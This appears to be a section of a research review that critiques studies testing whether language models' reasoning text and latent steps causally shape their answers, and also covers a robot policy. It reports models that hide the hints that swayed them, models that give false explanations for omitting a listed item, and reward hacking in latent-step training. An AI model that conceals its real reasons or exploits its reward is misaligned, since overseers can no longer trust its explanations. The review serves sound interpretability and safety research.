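
Researchers often test reasoning by adding a hint that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test treats incomplete explanations as false ones. They tested three small chat models on three sets of questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models failed to mention it at least 80% of the time.

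To test whether this reasoning still carried some of the hint's effect, the researchers then inserted reasoning written with the hint into a run without it and measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. They call this increase the natural indirect effect, which is the PIE in this report's terms. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the PIE was reliably above zero for every model and set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the effect through the reasoning for the metadata hint, and usually smaller for the black squares.

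So a model's reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. But this doesn't show that the model used the intermediate steps to reach its answer. The hint may have determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and the model may then have written a justification ending in "so the answer is B". Inserting that text into another run would make B more likely even if every earlier step were irrelevant. A useful control would be to remove any sentence that states or implies the conclusion before inserting the text.

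It is also uncertain how much of this reasoning left out the hint, because the language model that the researchers used to check detected only 31% of the cases where the reasoning did mention it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held, but the mediation analysis still needs the same check.

They also tested two larger models, including Qwen-3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. The professor's opinion had a measurable effect through Qwen-3-32B's reasoning on one of the two sets of questions. The metadata hint's effect through reasoning was negative on both sets, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A hint's direct and indirect effects can therefore have opposite signs, as they did for the door in the key-door room.

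Zaman and Srivastava sampled each answer many times to find out whether models would mention hints if they had more chances. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 answers from Gemma, one of the small models, would mention it was close to 0.9. A 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each answer would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Extra samples hardly helped the small models with the other two hints, which is more informative because it shows that what they report depends strongly on the kind of hint.

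### Inserting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the reasoning of three openly available models: DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3. They left out closed models because outsiders can't access their full reasoning.

The researchers asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models almost always included a certain item, such as Einstein. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to avoid that item. Some of these sentences gave an extreme reason ("I hate human") and others a plausible one, such as that political propaganda had exploited Einstein's name. For each of 50 questions, they sampled 100 answers per model under each condition:

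| Model | Answers including the item, nothing inserted (%) | Extreme reason inserted (%) | Plausible reason inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers in the direction it specified. But it contained an instruction to leave out an item, not a step from which the model had to draw a conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that these models tend to follow decisions that appear in their reasoning, but not that their own reasoning normally determines their answers. Inserting an instruction to avoid a different scientist would show how often the models omit Einstein merely because the inserted text is unusual.

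The researchers then asked the models why they had left out the item. When the reason was extreme, the models acknowledged it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and usually gave an unrelated explanation. When the reason was plausible, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it in 70.9% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-8B in 14.2%.

Some of these rates may be too low. The researchers say they asked the question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-up answers, which is the total number of runs with inserted text. If they included runs where the item was still on the list, DeepSeek-R1 could have acknowledged the plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where it followed that reason (35.3 / 56.4). Correcting for this would barely change the low rates for extreme reasons.

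Hao and colleagues also report that directions in the models' activations associated with sycophancy and deception became strongly active during the false explanations. This correlation doesn't show that those directions caused the explanations. To test that, researchers could reduce activity along each direction and check whether the models became more honest, using random directions of the same size as a control. A claim that some direction represents expected reward, or makes a model exploit flaws in its reward, would need the same kind of test.

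### Resampling one sentence at a time

Text that researchers write may differ from what the model would produce. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Thought Anchors* by having the model rewrite its own reasoning from a chosen sentence onward. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning had shaped its reasoning only indirectly. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences.

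They compared two ways to measure a sentence's importance. One is to stop the model just before and just after the sentence, make it answer immediately 100 times at each point, and compare the answers. By this measure, sentences containing calculations mattered most.

The other is to let the model continue to the end. The researchers generated 100 continuations that kept sentence S and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They discarded the cases where T meant nearly the same as S, and compared the final answers A with the formula

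importance = D_KL( p(A | T, with T unlike S) ‖ p(A | S) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the only possible answers are right and wrong, and the model is right 90% of the time with S and 50% of the time without it. The importance of S is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The measure doesn't show whether S helped or harmed, so the researchers also plotted accuracy.

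The most important sentences by this second measure were those in which the model planned, expressed doubt or went back to reconsider. Calculations mattered less, probably because earlier sentences had already committed the model to them. If the model loses a calculation that its plan requires, it can write it again.

One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A sentence in which the model decides to check its answer could strongly affect the final answer, even though forcing the model to answer right after that sentence might still give 20.

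Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later text from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. They did this to try to isolate the sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. The average was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total.

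Resampling takes a lot of compute, because 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences add up to about 14,400 for a single solution. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less compute. It estimates how much each part of the reasoning affects the probability of the parts that follow, and the number of runs through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Across four reasoning models and five sets of problems, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives tested. But it explains only reasoning that the model has already written, while resampling can also reveal that the model would have taken a completely different approach.

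### Looking behind the text

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) patches the activations produced as a model reads the reasoning text, and compares the loss of performance with the loss from matched control patches elsewhere. In several families of models, the reasoning text had its effect mainly through a narrow range of layers. In some cases, patching its activations reduced performance no more than the control patches did, even though the text looked plausible. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on the text more than larger models without such tuning did.

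The written and direct routes can also rely on the same internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies features that a model uses both when reasoning and when predicting an answer. Intervening on these shared features had, on average, 88% of the effect of intervening on all the features linked to the prediction. Control interventions of equal size had much smaller effects. But the shared features mattered about as much when the model answered directly as when it reasoned first, so we can't tell from their importance which route the model used.

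### Reasoning without words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. At each latent step, the model uses the activations from its last layer as its next input instead of choosing a word. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to switch between latent steps and ordinary text, with special markers around each latent stretch. They began with supervised training, then used Switch-GRPO, a version of GRPO adapted to latent steps.

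To test whether the latent steps matter, they replaced the activations that the model passed to each one. They focused on mathematics problems where the model had used latent steps and answered correctly, so its accuracy without any intervention was 100% by definition:

| Input to each latent step | Accuracy on the selected problems (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 100 | 0 |
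| A random vector of the same size | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| None, because the researchers skipped the latent steps | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| A vector of zeros | 33.3 | 66.7 |

A researcher who replaced these activations only with zeros would conclude that the model depends heavily on the information in them, but one who used only random vectors would conclude that the model barely needs that information. Both replacements remove the information about the problem, but a vector of zeros also has an abnormal magnitude. The network had never received such an input in training, and it may have failed for that reason.

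Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps perform computation that matters to the answer, and that the model depends on its specific activations. They suggest that zeros destroy the transition that carries the reasoning, while a random vector of the same size "preserves local geometry". But a random vector contains no information about the problem, so if the model needed the specific contents of its activations, random vectors should have done nearly as much damage as zeros. Most of the 66.7-point loss therefore seems to come from the abnormal input rather than the missing information.

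Even the 9.5-point loss is uncertain. The researchers don't give the number of selected problems, but the percentages fit 21 or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the random vectors changed the result on only two. The selection also exaggerates the harm, because the model already answered every selected problem correctly, so a disturbance could only lower the score.

However, random vectors could also understate what the latent steps do. During each step, the network can still attend to the problem and the earlier text, so it may rebuild the missing information. Skipping the steps prevents this, which could explain why it did more damage, though the difference would again be only two problems out of 21.

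A better replacement would be activations from a latent step on a different problem, which would have a natural size and direction but the wrong contents. A sharp fall in accuracy would show that the contents matter, and the evidence would be stronger if the model began to use numbers or methods from the other problem. Replacing one step at a time, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes for latent reasoning in general, would also show which steps the answer depends on. Yang and colleagues think the model does nearly all the useful computation as it enters a latent stretch, partly because it is ready to leave immediately. Their interventions can't confirm this because they changed every step at once.

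The experiment also provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning did to the latent steps. The researchers note that supervised training mainly shaped these activations, because Switch-GRPO directly adjusts only the model's choices of text and markers. They credit reinforcement learning with raising accuracy on problems with latent steps from 66.7% to 79.3%. But 79.3% matches the overall accuracy of a different, stronger run. In the run they analysed in detail, accuracy on problems with latent steps rose only from 66.7% to 67.8%.

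The reward included a bonus for correct answers that used latent steps, so frequent use of latent steps is poor evidence that they help. When training continued past about 1,200 updates, the model began using them on every problem, and the number of latent stretches per problem rose from about 1 to 13. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits the reward without doing the task better, but that label is questionable because the average reward fell.

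### From a vision-language model to a robot arm

Mediators can also lie between two parts of a system. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studies three robot policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In each, a vision-language model processes camera images and an instruction, and a separate action module uses that model's activations to produce movements. The experimental method is useful here, but the results may not apply to policies trained on reward, because these policies learned from recorded demonstrations.

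The researchers wanted to know what information passes between the two parts. It could be the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location to reach for. They patched activations from one run into another and designed three comparisons to tell these apart. Suppose that in the original run the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The table shows where the robot should reach after the patch:

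| Source of the patch | If it carries the layout | If it carries the object's identity | If it carries the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects swapped, instruction asks for the banana | Right | Right | Left |
| B: same layout, instruction asks for the banana | Left | Right | Right |
| C: objects swapped, instruction asks for the apple | Right | Left | Right |

No single comparison is enough, but each kind of information gives a different pattern across the three.

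To measure the effect, the researchers compared the robot's planned path in the original run, τ₀, with its path after the patch, τ_patch. They also calculated a reference path, τ_ref, by asking for the other object in the original scene:

E = (τ_patch − τ₀)·(τ_ref − τ₀) / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖²

E is 0 if the patch doesn't move the path towards the other object, and 1 if it moves it all the way.

In MolmoBot, patching only the connection from layer 24 to the action module gave an average E above 0.5 in comparisons B and C, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. The other two policies also had a narrow range of influential layers, though patching single connections had smaller effects. In comparison A, E was never more than 0.022 from zero, which is the pattern for a target location.

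The action module might instead have received the layout and the object's identity separately and combined them itself. The researchers tested this by patching only the image or only the text in the same layers. If either kind of information were still separate, this would have changed the robot's target in comparison A, but it had almost no effect. Patches in earlier layers showed that the image activations carried the layout and the activations for the object's word carried its identity. In later layers, activations for other words in the prompt carried the resulting location, even when the wording was the same in both runs.

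The researchers then built versions of MolmoBot whose action modules received activations from only a few layers. Across 3,000 simulated episodes, a version trained with layers 23 to 25 succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the original, which used all 36. As a control, they adapted the original to use a single layer. The version with layer 24 succeeded 44.5% of the time, and the one with layer 12 only 17.8%.

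These results confirm that the layers around 24 contain enough information for the task. They don't show that the original policy used only those layers, because further training could have taught the new versions to send information through whichever connections remained. When the researchers patched every connection in the original policies except the most influential ones, the robots' paths still shifted noticeably, so other layers also carried some of the effect. Layer 12 is only one control, and it may have failed because it comes before the network has computed the location. Testing several later layers would show whether layer 24 is special or whether any layer after that computation would work.

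The patching experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects and the first moment of each episode, when both objects were in view. They therefore don't show what the action module relies on later, for example while the robot is closing its gripper.
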